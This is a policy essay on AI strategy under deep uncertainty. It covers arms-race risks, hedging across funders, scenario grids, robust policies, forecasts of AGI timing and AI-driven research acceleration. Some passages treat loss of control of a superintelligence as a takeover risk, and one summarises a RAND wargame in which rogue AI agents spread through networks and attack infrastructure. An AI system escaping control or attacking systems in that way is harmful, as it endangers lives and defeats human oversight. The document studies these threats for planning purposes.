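Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no country can be confident of winning. Researchers keep finding methods that need less computing power than anyone expected, and AI is starting to speed up AI research, which makes the next advance harder to predict. A technical lead may not become a military lead, because new weapons often behave unexpectedly in battle. States also don't know what their rivals know. In 2023, American officials discovered that a Chinese hacking operation called Volt Typhoon had been inside critical US infrastructure for years.

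Better intelligence would not make the race safe either. Drexler warns that a country that believed it was losing might see this as a threat to its existence and respond with extreme measures, possibly including nuclear weapons. Its reason to strike first would grow as its rival became more certain of winning.

Drexler recommends starting with small cooperative steps, such as shared safety standards and ways to verify each other's claims, which he thinks would probably benefit everyone. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he accepts that states will keep competing for now but wants them to plan for a late turn towards cooperation, when advanced AI could help them build defensive weapons and inspection systems quickly. This is a form of hedging, although he doesn't use the word for his own proposal.

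A bet can be worth making even when winning is uncertain. The funder who needs 10 points bets knowing that she will lose four times out of five. Drexler's argument therefore also depends on the claims that losing would be disastrous and that cooperation would be worth almost as much as victory. He makes both claims, and the second rests on the argument about abundance that MacAskill summarised.

Suppose that victory is worth 100, a shared outcome 80 and disaster 0, and that a country has a 30 per cent chance of winning the race. Cooperation is better if its chance of working is above 37.5 per cent. A leader who accepted all of Drexler's claims about uncertainty could still prefer to race if she thought that rivals would cheat two times out of three. Drexler's proposed work on verification addresses this problem by making cheating harder.

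His late turn towards cooperation is also risky. Leaders would have to change course before anyone won the race or lost control of a superintelligence, and they would have little time if progress were as rapid as Barnett and Scher assume.

### Diversifying across actors

A single organisation can make a bold bet while the field as a whole stays diversified. Suppose five funders each back a different approach, each approach has a 20 per cent chance of success, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent. If all five back the same approach, the chance of success is only 20 per cent.

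Funders don't always have to specialise to get this benefit. If each divided its money equally among the same five laboratories, every laboratory would receive as much as it would from a single dedicated funder. Staff time is harder to divide, because someone who spends one day a week on each of five subjects may never master any of them. The argument for concentrating is therefore stronger for research groups.

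An organisation can change its bet, as MIRI did. According to its 2024 strategy update, it concentrated from 2013 on the theory of intelligent agents, moved in 2017–2020 to alignment research that involved more engineering, and then made policy and communications its top priority. It could leave a line of work because other groups were still doing alignment research.

Raynor proposed a similar division of labour within companies. Operating divisions commit to their own strategies, while head office buys options on alternatives, such as a small stake in a company with a competing technology. But the AI field has no head office to notice that everyone has made the same bet. Like the five American proposals for governing AI, the funders' approaches may share assumptions. If so, the chance that at least one succeeds could be much closer to 20 per cent than to 67 per cent.

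### Bets that cannot share a portfolio

Some bets prevent others from succeeding. A halt needs every leading state to take part, so a single state that bets on victory can ruin it. If each of five states has an independent 90 per cent chance of joining and staying in, the chance that all five do so is only 59 per cent.

A government in a national race also wants its data centres to be secret and well protected, while deterrence by sabotage requires rivals to be able to see and damage them. A government could not safely fortify a few sites as a precaution, because Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortification could make rivals fear a bid for dominance.

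The damage from a failed bet may also spread to everyone. When Betamax failed, Sony lost money and its competitors carried on. A developer that lost control of a superintelligence could end every other strategy along with its own. More independent attempts to build superintelligence might therefore raise the chance of disaster, even if they also raised the chance that one succeeded. If five attempts each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 41 per cent.

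A portfolio can include both a halt and deterrence by sabotage for some time, because both need reliable records of where AI chips are and inspectors who can check what data centres are doing. The two conflict if a state carries out an attack, since the victim would then be less willing to admit inspectors or sign a treaty. A private funder can support chip tracking, inspection methods and alignment research without undermining any of them. A government that starts a race has much less freedom to combine strategies, because its rivals will plan for the race whatever else it funds.

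## What AI strategists have taken from these methods

Strategists need a way to compare AI strategies before they can combine them, and some have looked for one in the methods for deep uncertainty. For example, *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites the field's 2019 handbook and RAND's page on robust decision making. So far, AI strategists have mostly taken up scenarios, hedges and the search for measures that suit many futures, but have made little use of the computer models used in the field's work on water and climate.

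### Grids of scenarios

Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. A planner chooses some strategic parameters, gives each a few possible values, and treats every combination as a scenario. The planner then asks how a strategy would do in each scenario.

The simplest sets of scenarios vary one parameter. The economist Anton Korinek considered three futures: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. Anthropic described an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic case for how hard it will be to make AI safe. In the pessimistic case, its safety techniques would fail, and good ways of measuring safety would help it convince others that the problem has no solution. Convergence Analysis combined the two lists into a grid of nine scenarios.

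A grid can reveal effects that planners miss if they consider each parameter alone. Suppose a planner gives fast AGI a score of 90 if alignment is easy and 10 if it is hard, and gives slow AGI 80 if alignment is easy and 50 if it is hard. If she thinks easy and hard alignment are equally likely, slow AGI averages 65 and fast AGI averages 50. If she compared only these averages, she would always try to slow AI down, even though fast AGI scores higher when alignment is easy.

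Convergence Analysis thinks people can work through scenarios by hand for about four to six parameters at most. Hua and Belfield used five, including the speed of progress and the number of leading developers, to study whether European competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops. Four parameters had three possible values and one had six, which gives 3⁴ × 6 = 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield assessed the law against each parameter separately, which made the work manageable but could hide interactions between them.

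Kilian and colleagues listed 14 parameters with 47 values in total, which gave 15,116,544 possible combinations. Because that was too many to examine individually, they surveyed experts about each parameter and used a computational method, general morphological analysis, to find four scenarios that best represented clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios are only as accurate as the experts' predictions. This is a problem for planners who turned to scenarios because they distrusted forecasts.

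Clarke and colleagues drew a diagram of how 26 parameters affect one another and the chance of an existential catastrophe. A planner can represent a strategy as a change to one parameter and trace how that change affects the risk. But the diagram takes a lot of work to get right, and Convergence Analysis doubts that a simple chart of causes and effects can capture something so complex and unprecedented.

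The number of combinations is a smaller obstacle than it seems. RAND's analysts faced even more combinations in their terrorism insurance study, but they could test a sample because they had a model that scored each future quickly. AI planners usually have to judge each scenario themselves, so they can consider only a handful.

### Eight worlds for American policy

Sullivan and Feldman (2026) drew up a grid for the US government in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Jake Sullivan was the national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman had built AI systems for the government. Their fixed aim is to use AI to strengthen national security, widely shared prosperity and democratic values. They then ask whether progress will lead to superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is racing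 to build the most advanced AI.

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main task for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Achievable | Hard | Racing | Get there first while managing the risk of losing control |
| 2 | Achievable | Hard | Not racing | Use a large lead in ways other countries can trust |
| 3 | Achievable | Easy | Racing | Prepare to withstand AI-enabled attacks |
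| 4 | Achievable | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| 5 | Not for now | Hard | Racing | Keep up research and spread American systems early |
| 6 | Not for now | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into safe, shared benefits |
| 7 | Not for now | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems faster than China spreads its own |
| 8 | Not for now | Easy | Not racing | Make trusted systems the default for industry worldwide |

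Officials would choose the world they think most likely as a base case and test each policy against it. They would also hedge against the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones, and look for policies that work in several worlds or that they can reverse. Sullivan and Feldman want the government to have a plan ready for all eight worlds. To revise the odds of each world, intelligence agencies would watch the pace of progress, Chinese investment, and how quickly rivals copy new abilities.

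Their comments on export controls for AI chips show how the grid can reveal when a policy fails. They would tighten the controls as far as possible in World 1 and keep them in World 5. In World 3 the controls would be useless if China had its own supply of advanced chips, but could otherwise buy time. In World 7 they would do little good and might hinder the spread of American systems. The controls therefore tend to fail when rivals can catch up easily. A RAND analyst would use scenario discovery to look for this kind of condition, but a reader can find it in the grid by hand.

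The base case is the weakest part of the framework. Suppose officials are 60 per cent confident in their answer to each of the three questions, and the answers are independent. The base case they plan around then has a 22 per cent chance of being right (0.6³). Dewar and colleagues thought planners could reasonably rely on the most likely future if it had at least an even chance. To reach that threshold, officials would need to be about 79 per cent sure of every answer.

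The answers probably depend on one another, and they can change. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, which would turn World 2 into World 1. Their hedges should limit the damage from a wrong base case, but the base case still determines where most of the money goes.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends against anchoring plans on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures", because tools for harder futures, such as secure data centres, often work well in easier ones. But a huge emergency programme to build superintelligence, which might make sense in World 1, would waste money in World 6 and could provoke China to race.

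The grid also leaves out whether people could control a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control as a risk within several worlds, and suggest a later version might distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. Planners who fear an AI takeover would want that question in the first version. The essay doesn't specify how much a signal must change before officials should change policy.

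Some strategists use grids mainly for prediction. For the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt and Segal asked foreign policy experts how AI's capabilities and governance would affect the global order by 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* plots the results on a grid of four worlds. Such a grid can show where experts agree, but planners also need to know which policies would work if the experts are wrong.

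### Measures that suit many plans

Delaney and colleagues looked for robust measures in a different way. They described nine strategic visions, which differ in how far governments are involved, how centralised AI development is, and how rival states relate to one another. They rated each vision on its feasibility and its effect on the risks of takeover, war and concentrated power, then asked which policies each vision's supporters would want.

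Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost all the visions, but a larger American lead over China is less valuable in those that depend on a balance of power. Delaney and colleagues also identify the factual questions on which the choice of vision depends, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between states.

A measure that suits many visions of AI's future is useful to a funder who can't choose between them. Supporters of different visions may still want different versions of the measure. For example, deterrence by sabotage works only if rival governments can see into each other's AI projects.

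The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tested individual policy options against five scenarios. Its *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* presents twenty that perform well in all five. The researchers also judged how urgent, politically realistic and difficult each option was, and grouped the options under three goals: building competitiveness, defending digital sovereignty and leading global governance.

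The think tank used the same five scenarios to find the options and to test them, which makes the test easier to pass. Suppose a useless measure has an even chance of looking good in each scenario. If its scores are independent, about three in 100 useless measures would look good in all five. Testing the options in new futures as well, as in robust decision making, would make the test harder.

Others look for "no-regrets" actions, which are worth taking however AI develops. The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, brought together experts from universities, industry and government in June 2025. The Federation published the findings and policy options in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026).

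A "no regrets" measure is worth more than it costs in every future, but a government with a limited budget can still regret choosing it. Suppose a security programme costs 2 points and brings 5 in every future. If the same money would bring 10 points when spent on pandemic defences in a future with an engineered virus, choosing security causes a regret of 5 in that future.

### Resilience

Resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover, is attractive under deep uncertainty because planners don't need to know exactly what will go wrong. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

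In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (RAND, 2026) uses four scenarios to explore how the costs of AI risks could reduce AI's benefits, and makes an economic argument that a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive one. Suppose AI adds 3 per cent a year to the output of two countries that start equal, but accidents cut that growth by 1 percentage point in the first and 2 in the second. After 20 years, the first country's output would be about 22 per cent larger. This reasoning works for accidents that are frequent and survivable, but a single catastrophe could outweigh years of steady gains.

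In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply resilience to military competition. They worry that states will race to build AGI because each expects whoever gets there first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many long-term options open as possible, and they do not try to win the race or slow it down.

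A rival should have less reason to attack if the victim can survive. Suppose an attack gains the rival 100 points if the victim's defences collapse and nothing otherwise, and uses resources worth 40 points either way. With a 60 per cent chance of collapse, the rival gains 20 points on average. If better defences cut the chance to 30 per cent, the rival loses 10 points on average.

Unlike deterrence by sabotage, this strategy doesn't require anyone to discover a rival's secret project in time. But engineers have to build defences against weapons that nobody has seen yet. The strategy also seems better suited to an attack by another state than to a superintelligence that escapes human control, which a country may not be able to withstand.

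### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises let people practise responding to a crisis before it happens, and are meant to help officials react better to a real one. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the American government will probably deal with AGI mainly by responding to crises and incidents, because its effects are too uncertain for officials to address them all in advance. This is close to predicting that policy will be emergent.

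Each exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players. In the four sessions of "Robot Insurgency", the players acted as the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents spreading through computer systems around the world.

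All four groups tried to work out who was to blame, because the best responses to China and to a rogue AI were incompatible. If China had attacked, players wanted a forceful response that would deter it from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had attacked, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They also listed "no-regret" responses that made sense either way, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

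Two groups of players worked backwards from the disaster to find what could have been done beforehand, such as building shutdown switches into networked machines. Robinson's energy planners had also worked backwards, but from a future they wanted. The players also wanted government experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, and a response plan written before the crisis.

RAND's Rich Girven says the team has run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, China announces a $200 billion effort to build AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have AGI already and asks for government support. Players who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to consider steps that might help American AI but make a crisis more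 dangerous. In assumption-based planning terms, that belief was a load-bearing assumption.

RAND calls each scenario a "signpost" on the way to a future transformed by AI. An adaptive plan would need earlier signposts, since an attack that has already killed 26 people leaves little time to prepare. The findings also depend on who played, and 33 of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency sessions were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The players' requests for capabilities are useful suggestions, but the exercises did not test whether those capabilities would have stopped the attack.

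### Proposals for computer models

Some people want to apply the whole computational method to AI. *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, based on a 2022 conference talk in Berlin, is the first of two articles on the Effective Altruism Forum that explain how. The author recommends agent-based models, in which many simulated people or organisations follow their own rules and affect one another.

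A model of one average company would miss how a few reckless companies can change the behaviour of a whole industry. Suppose regulators fine AI companies 40 points for skipping safety tests and catch one offender in five, so the expected fine is 8. Skipping the tests saves a company 6 points, plus 1 for every competitor that also skips them. If one reckless company always skips the tests, the others would save 7 points by skipping them too, which is less than the expected fine, so they comply. If there are three reckless companies, the others would save 9, so they all skip the tests.

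The author suggests combining such a model with many-objective robust decision making, which searches for plans as well as testing them. Once scenario discovery has shown where results are worst, the search has four steps:

1. Analysts choose a few varied futures from among the worst.
2. For each one, an algorithm repeatedly combines and alters policies, and keeps the best.
3. Analysts test the surviving policies in tens of thousands of other futures.
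4. If no policy holds up, they repeat the search.

The algorithm keeps any policy that no other policy beats on one measure without doing worse on another, so it doesn't need a single score. Suppose four policies score (4, 5), (5, 3), (8, 6) and (6, 8) for safety and economic benefit. The algorithm drops the first two because the third beats them on both measures. It keeps the last two because the third is safer and the fourth brings more economic benefit.

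The second article sketches how analysts might apply the method to fairness in AI systems and to existential risk. The sketches, which the author calls rough and preliminary, include no working model. The author admits that simple models can misrepresent a complex world, that officials may find the results overwhelming, and that the computing could take months. One reader objected that when people's values conflict, some values have to lose, so combining them into one score may be reasonable. The method can show officials the tradeoffs between values, but someone still has to decide which values take priority.

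Another advocate proposed in 2026 that someone build a shared model of AI governance that could generate tens of thousands of futures. Research groups would adapt it to their own plans, perhaps with help from a consultancy. The advocate had seen wargames and forecasts in AI governance, but no computational exploration of this kind. A mistake in a shared model could lead many groups to the same bad plan, which would undo some of the benefit of having different funders and researchers back different approaches.

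Simulation can be useful without accurate predictions. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) explains that even a simplified model can reveal unintended consequences before a government adopts a policy. In the licensing example, officials who saw the tipping point might decide to catch more offenders or raise the fine.

### What they have left out

Each of the main works takes part of a method and leaves out another part.

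| Work | Element borrowed | Element left out |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence Analysis on scenario planning | Scenarios built from strategic parameters | A test of a particular strategy across the grid |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Scenarios, hedges and signposts | Triggers, and odds for each world |
| Delaney and colleagues | Policies that suit many strategies | A model, since the ratings are subjective |
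| CFG | Options that perform well in every scenario | Separate scenarios for finding and testing the options |
| Frelinger and Mueller | Resilience and keeping options open | A choice between winning the race and slowing it |
| Smith and colleagues | No-regret responses and backcasting | A test of whether the responses would work |
| *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* and its sequel | Simulation and the search for robust policies | A working model of AI governance |

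Published work that tests AI strategies in thousands of simulated futures is hard to find, and so are regret tables and numerical triggers for a national strategy. Developers' if-then commitments resemble triggers, but each covers only one company's models. Governments may have done classified work of this kind.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) treats the race to AGI as a series of games and works out the players' likely moves and payoffs. Game theory can represent a rival that responds to a plan, which robust decision making handles poorly. But the analyst has to decide what each player stands to gain, and small changes to these payoffs can change the result. Analysts could combine the two methods by running the same game with thousands of different sets of payoffs.

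Two likely reasons for the gap are that planners lack a trusted model and have no agreed unit for regret. Bloom could measure regret in water on the Colorado River, but no such unit exists for comparing a war, a lost cure and the concentration of power.

The Colorado study also had clients, the states and the federal government, who would have to live with the results. No single body has that role for AI, and the advocate of a shared model doubted that small research groups would have time to use one. The Colorado work also took more than two years, and a similarly detailed study of AI might go out of date quickly.

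Officials may have their own reasons not to publish triggers. A rival that knows exactly what would provoke a response can stop just short of it, and voters can more easily hold a government to a number than to a promise to watch events closely.

Officials could still do a smaller exercise in an afternoon by scoring ten policies in each of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds, 80 scores in all. The scores would be guesses, but officials could change the ones they disagreed about and see whether the best policy changed. If it did, they would know which questions to research first.

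## How uncertain the main questions about advanced AI are

If officials find that their best policy depends on one question, such as how fast AI will advance, they need to know whether anyone can answer it. Consultants and policy analysts have drawn up scales that sort questions by how well they can be answered.

### Two scales

In 1997, the consultants Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie published a way to sort decisions by residual uncertainty, which is whatever remains unknown after the best possible analysis. Their McKinsey Quarterly article *Strategy under uncertainty* matches each of four levels of uncertainty with a kind of planning.

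| Level | What planners know | How to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Clear enough future | One forecast is precise enough to act on | Choose the strategy that does best on the forecast |
| Alternative futures | One of a few distinct outcomes will happen | Estimate the odds, value each strategy in each outcome, and watch for trigger points |
| Range of futures | The outcome will fall somewhere between known limits | Test strategies in no more than four or five scenarios |
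| True ambiguity | Nobody can set the limits or list all the variables | Track early indicators, and ask what one must believe to justify an investment |

American telephone companies faced alternative futures in late 1995, when Congress might or might not pass a law opening up local markets. A company entering India faced a range of outcomes if its best research could only narrow the share of customers who would buy its product to between 10 and 30 per cent. Investors in Russia in 1992 faced true ambiguity, because they could not predict property law, supply chains or demand, which all affected one another.

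Courtney and colleagues think true ambiguity is rare, and Courtney's later book had little advice for it, according to Hinesight's *Foresight classics 2020 foresight characterizes uncertainty*. Walker, Marchau and colleagues, whose 2019 handbook covers methods for deep uncertainty, pay it much more attention. They ask whether planners can attach probabilities to the possible futures, and reserve the word "deep" for their highest level of uncertainty. That level includes cases with many plausible futures, for which they recommend robust and adaptive methods, and cases in which planners know only that they do not know. They also rate uncertainty separately for the outside world, the model, the results and the weights people give to the results, so a decision can involve a well-understood model and deep disagreement about values.

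The scales also lead planners to consider different futures. Courtney and colleagues advise covering the range of probable outcomes rather than every possible one. That suits a company entering India, but a planner most worried about an unlikely catastrophe would end up leaving it out.

### Computing power, spending and benchmarks

The amount of computing power available is the most predictable of the main AI questions. To train a model next year, developers need a data centre that is already running or nearly finished, so a planner can treat the total a year ahead as clear enough. Further ahead, the total becomes a range because it depends on investors continuing to provide huge sums, which Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes as uncertain.

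Forecasters have found spending and AI's abilities harder to predict. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts and other people's against 18 months of results, including those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on LEAP, a regular survey of experts and superforecasters, and the institute's 2025 posts cover an earlier tournament.

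| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
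| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters: 2.3%; experts: 8.6% | AI won gold in July 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters on both tests and still underestimated it. He blames part of his error on misreading the scores. On a steady trend, doubling from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as doubling from 10 to 20, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

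Other forecasters expected too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions by famous people, four of which were too early, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny and hand-picked, and it favours attention-getting predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo ran a fuller test in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which graded their own scenario, in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they described, and later raised that to about 75. Todd thinks forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now.

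Test scores may also be a poor guide to how much useful work AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends imply. He found that the gap widened between June and October 2026.

Forecasts of benchmark progress a year or two ahead should therefore be ranges. They are still useful, but planners should use a wider range than the forecaster gives and update it often.

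### The date of AGI

The LEAP panel defined AGI strictly, as a system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it did arrive, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

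The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2027 scenario, expects much faster progress. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

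That last milestone is the closest to LEAP's definition of AGI. Multiplying the panel's 80 per cent by its 25 per cent gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. The AI Futures forecasters give a similar event two or three times that chance of happening more than a decade earlier. The gap may narrow when the panel next answers, because it was surveyed before much of the year's progress.

Forecasts also differ because they define AGI differently. A Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026 used a looser definition, and 22 per cent said that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Another 24 per cent expected it within two years, while 52 per cent thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without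 defining it, so nobody will be able to judge whether the prediction was right.

Most forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they used to. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he was saying two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He admits that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments pay attention. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the average estimate on the public forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five over a four-year period. It concludes that every group of experts it reviewed has shortened its estimates and that none is especially reliable.

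Such a steady drift toward earlier dates suggests that forecasters may not have used all their evidence. If they had, their dates would move later about as often as earlier. Forecasts have sometimes moved later. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been faster than the historical rate but well short of the very fast case he had thought possible. But the drift could also come from one fact, such as faster growth since 2024, that surprised everyone in the same direction for two years. Planners can't safely assume that the drift will continue.

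Earlier forecasts also had a weak track record. Convergence Analysis reports that in researcher surveys such as *Thousands of AI authors*, the phrasing of a question changed the answers so much that the organisers warned against relying on them. It also cites an analysis in which Metaculus forecasters "narrowly" beat chance in a 2019 AI tournament.

The date of AGI is deeply uncertain because people disagree about which model to use as well as about the figures. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. A planner who used one expert's whole range would therefore miss much of the uncertainty. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that a plan is bad if it needs superintelligence to arrive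 after 2027, and also bad if it fails when superintelligence takes longer.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

If AI speeds up AI research, each generation of models may arrive sooner than the last. If the next generation takes 12 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, ten generations would take about six and a half years. If each instead took 10 per cent longer because the remaining problems were harder, ten would take about 16 years. Planners would need to know whether development times are shrinking or growing, and a year or two of noisy data may not show this.

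The best evidence so far comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The estimate falls to 1.4 times if it includes other developers' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

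Outsiders can check little of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. The researchers saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but they said they had no confidence in that conclusion, and their view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project. A week later, OpenAI published richer data about its own work and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure, as Mother Jones reported.

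Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for a 1.7-times speed-up at Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast gave a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 per cent chance. Suppose they had fully trusted that forecast, and thought METR's researchers would report such a result 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 15 per cent of the time if it were false. They should then have raised the probability from 4 per cent to about 18 per cent. They raised it much further because they also concluded that their model was wrong, though they could not settle on which of several possible reasons explained the error. Doubt about the model itself is a mark of deep uncertainty.

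Even when they accept the new figure, their methods give different dates for an AI that replaces human researchers. Their main model gives a median of February 2027, while a simple extrapolation from employees' own reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. Whether AI research is self-reinforcing is deeply uncertain today, but evidence could settle this question sooner than the others. Similar data from three or four developers, without the redactions, would greatly reduce the uncertainty.

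### Alignment, attack and defence

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are the closest thing to a forecast of how hard alignment will be, though that risk also depends on when AGI arrives and who builds it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters and gave them incentives to persuade one another. After months of debate and millions of words, the experts still gave much higher odds of extinction than the superforecasters did. Convergence Analysis quotes the organisers, who could not explain why neither group had persuaded the other.

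Alignment is deeply uncertain, possibly to the point where nobody can list the outcomes. A method could work on one generation of models and fail on the next, and researchers may not have thought of the failure that matters most. Anthropic simplifies this uncertainty into a few distinct futures (optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic), which is useful for one company's planning.

The balance between attack and defence is deeply uncertain for a different reason. It depends on choices people have yet to make. Suppose attackers need five days to exploit a software flaw and hospitals need ten to repair it. If AI halves both times, attackers still get there first. If hospitals adopt AI faster and cut their repair time to two days, they fix the flaw before it can be exploited. A forecaster could estimate a range for such times in one industry over the next year, but not for all biological, digital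 and military attacks over 20 years, especially when states hide their weapons. Governments can also shift the balance by paying for defences, so they should treat it partly as something policy can change.

### Which outcomes are good

Surveys show that people disagree about whether AI will do good. Among LEAP's participants, 58 per cent of experts and 70 per cent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42 per cent of the public. These answers depend on values as well as predictions. In the same survey, 73 per cent of experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems, and 68 per cent expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Two people could accept both predictions and still disagree about whether the result was good, because one cares more about relationships.

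This question doesn't fit Courtney and colleagues' scale, which measures only how well planners can foresee events. On Walker and Marchau's scale, it involves deep uncertainty about weights. Debate and negotiation might narrow that uncertainty.

### Whether "deep" adds anything

Some statisticians would reject the term "deep uncertainty". In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain rules of consistency acts as though they had assigned a probability to every event and a score to every result, even if they refuse to state the odds. For example, if officials in the government that has money for only one AI programme choose the standards body over the emergency effort, they are acting as if the chance of fast progress were below about 43 per cent.

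Betting on inconsistent odds can also guarantee a loss. Someone who pays $60 for a ticket worth $100 if AGI arrives by 2040, and another $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't, loses $20 whatever happens.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes how psychologists have used this standard to judge human reasoning, often in tasks with known odds, such as drawing balls from an urn. Critics reply that real uncertainty is often hard to express as precise probabilities, an objection with three main versions.

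People can use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Suppose officials will say only that the chance of fast progress is between 35 and 75 per cent. At the midpoint, 55 per cent, the emergency effort has an expected score of 6.2, and splitting the money scores 5.9. But if officials compare the lowest expected score each programme could have within the range, they make the more cautious choice of splitting the money, which scores 5.5 against 5.4.

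The philosopher Adam Elga showed in 2010 that such caution can lead people to turn down a certain gain. Suppose one bet wins 15 if progress is slow and loses 10 if it is fast, and a second bet loses 10 if progress is slow and wins 15 if it is fast. Anyone who takes both gains 5 for certain. Officials who put the chance of fast progress between 30 and 70 per cent, and judge each bet by its worst expected result, would refuse both, because that result is a loss of 2.5 for each. They can avoid this mistake by judging the bets together.

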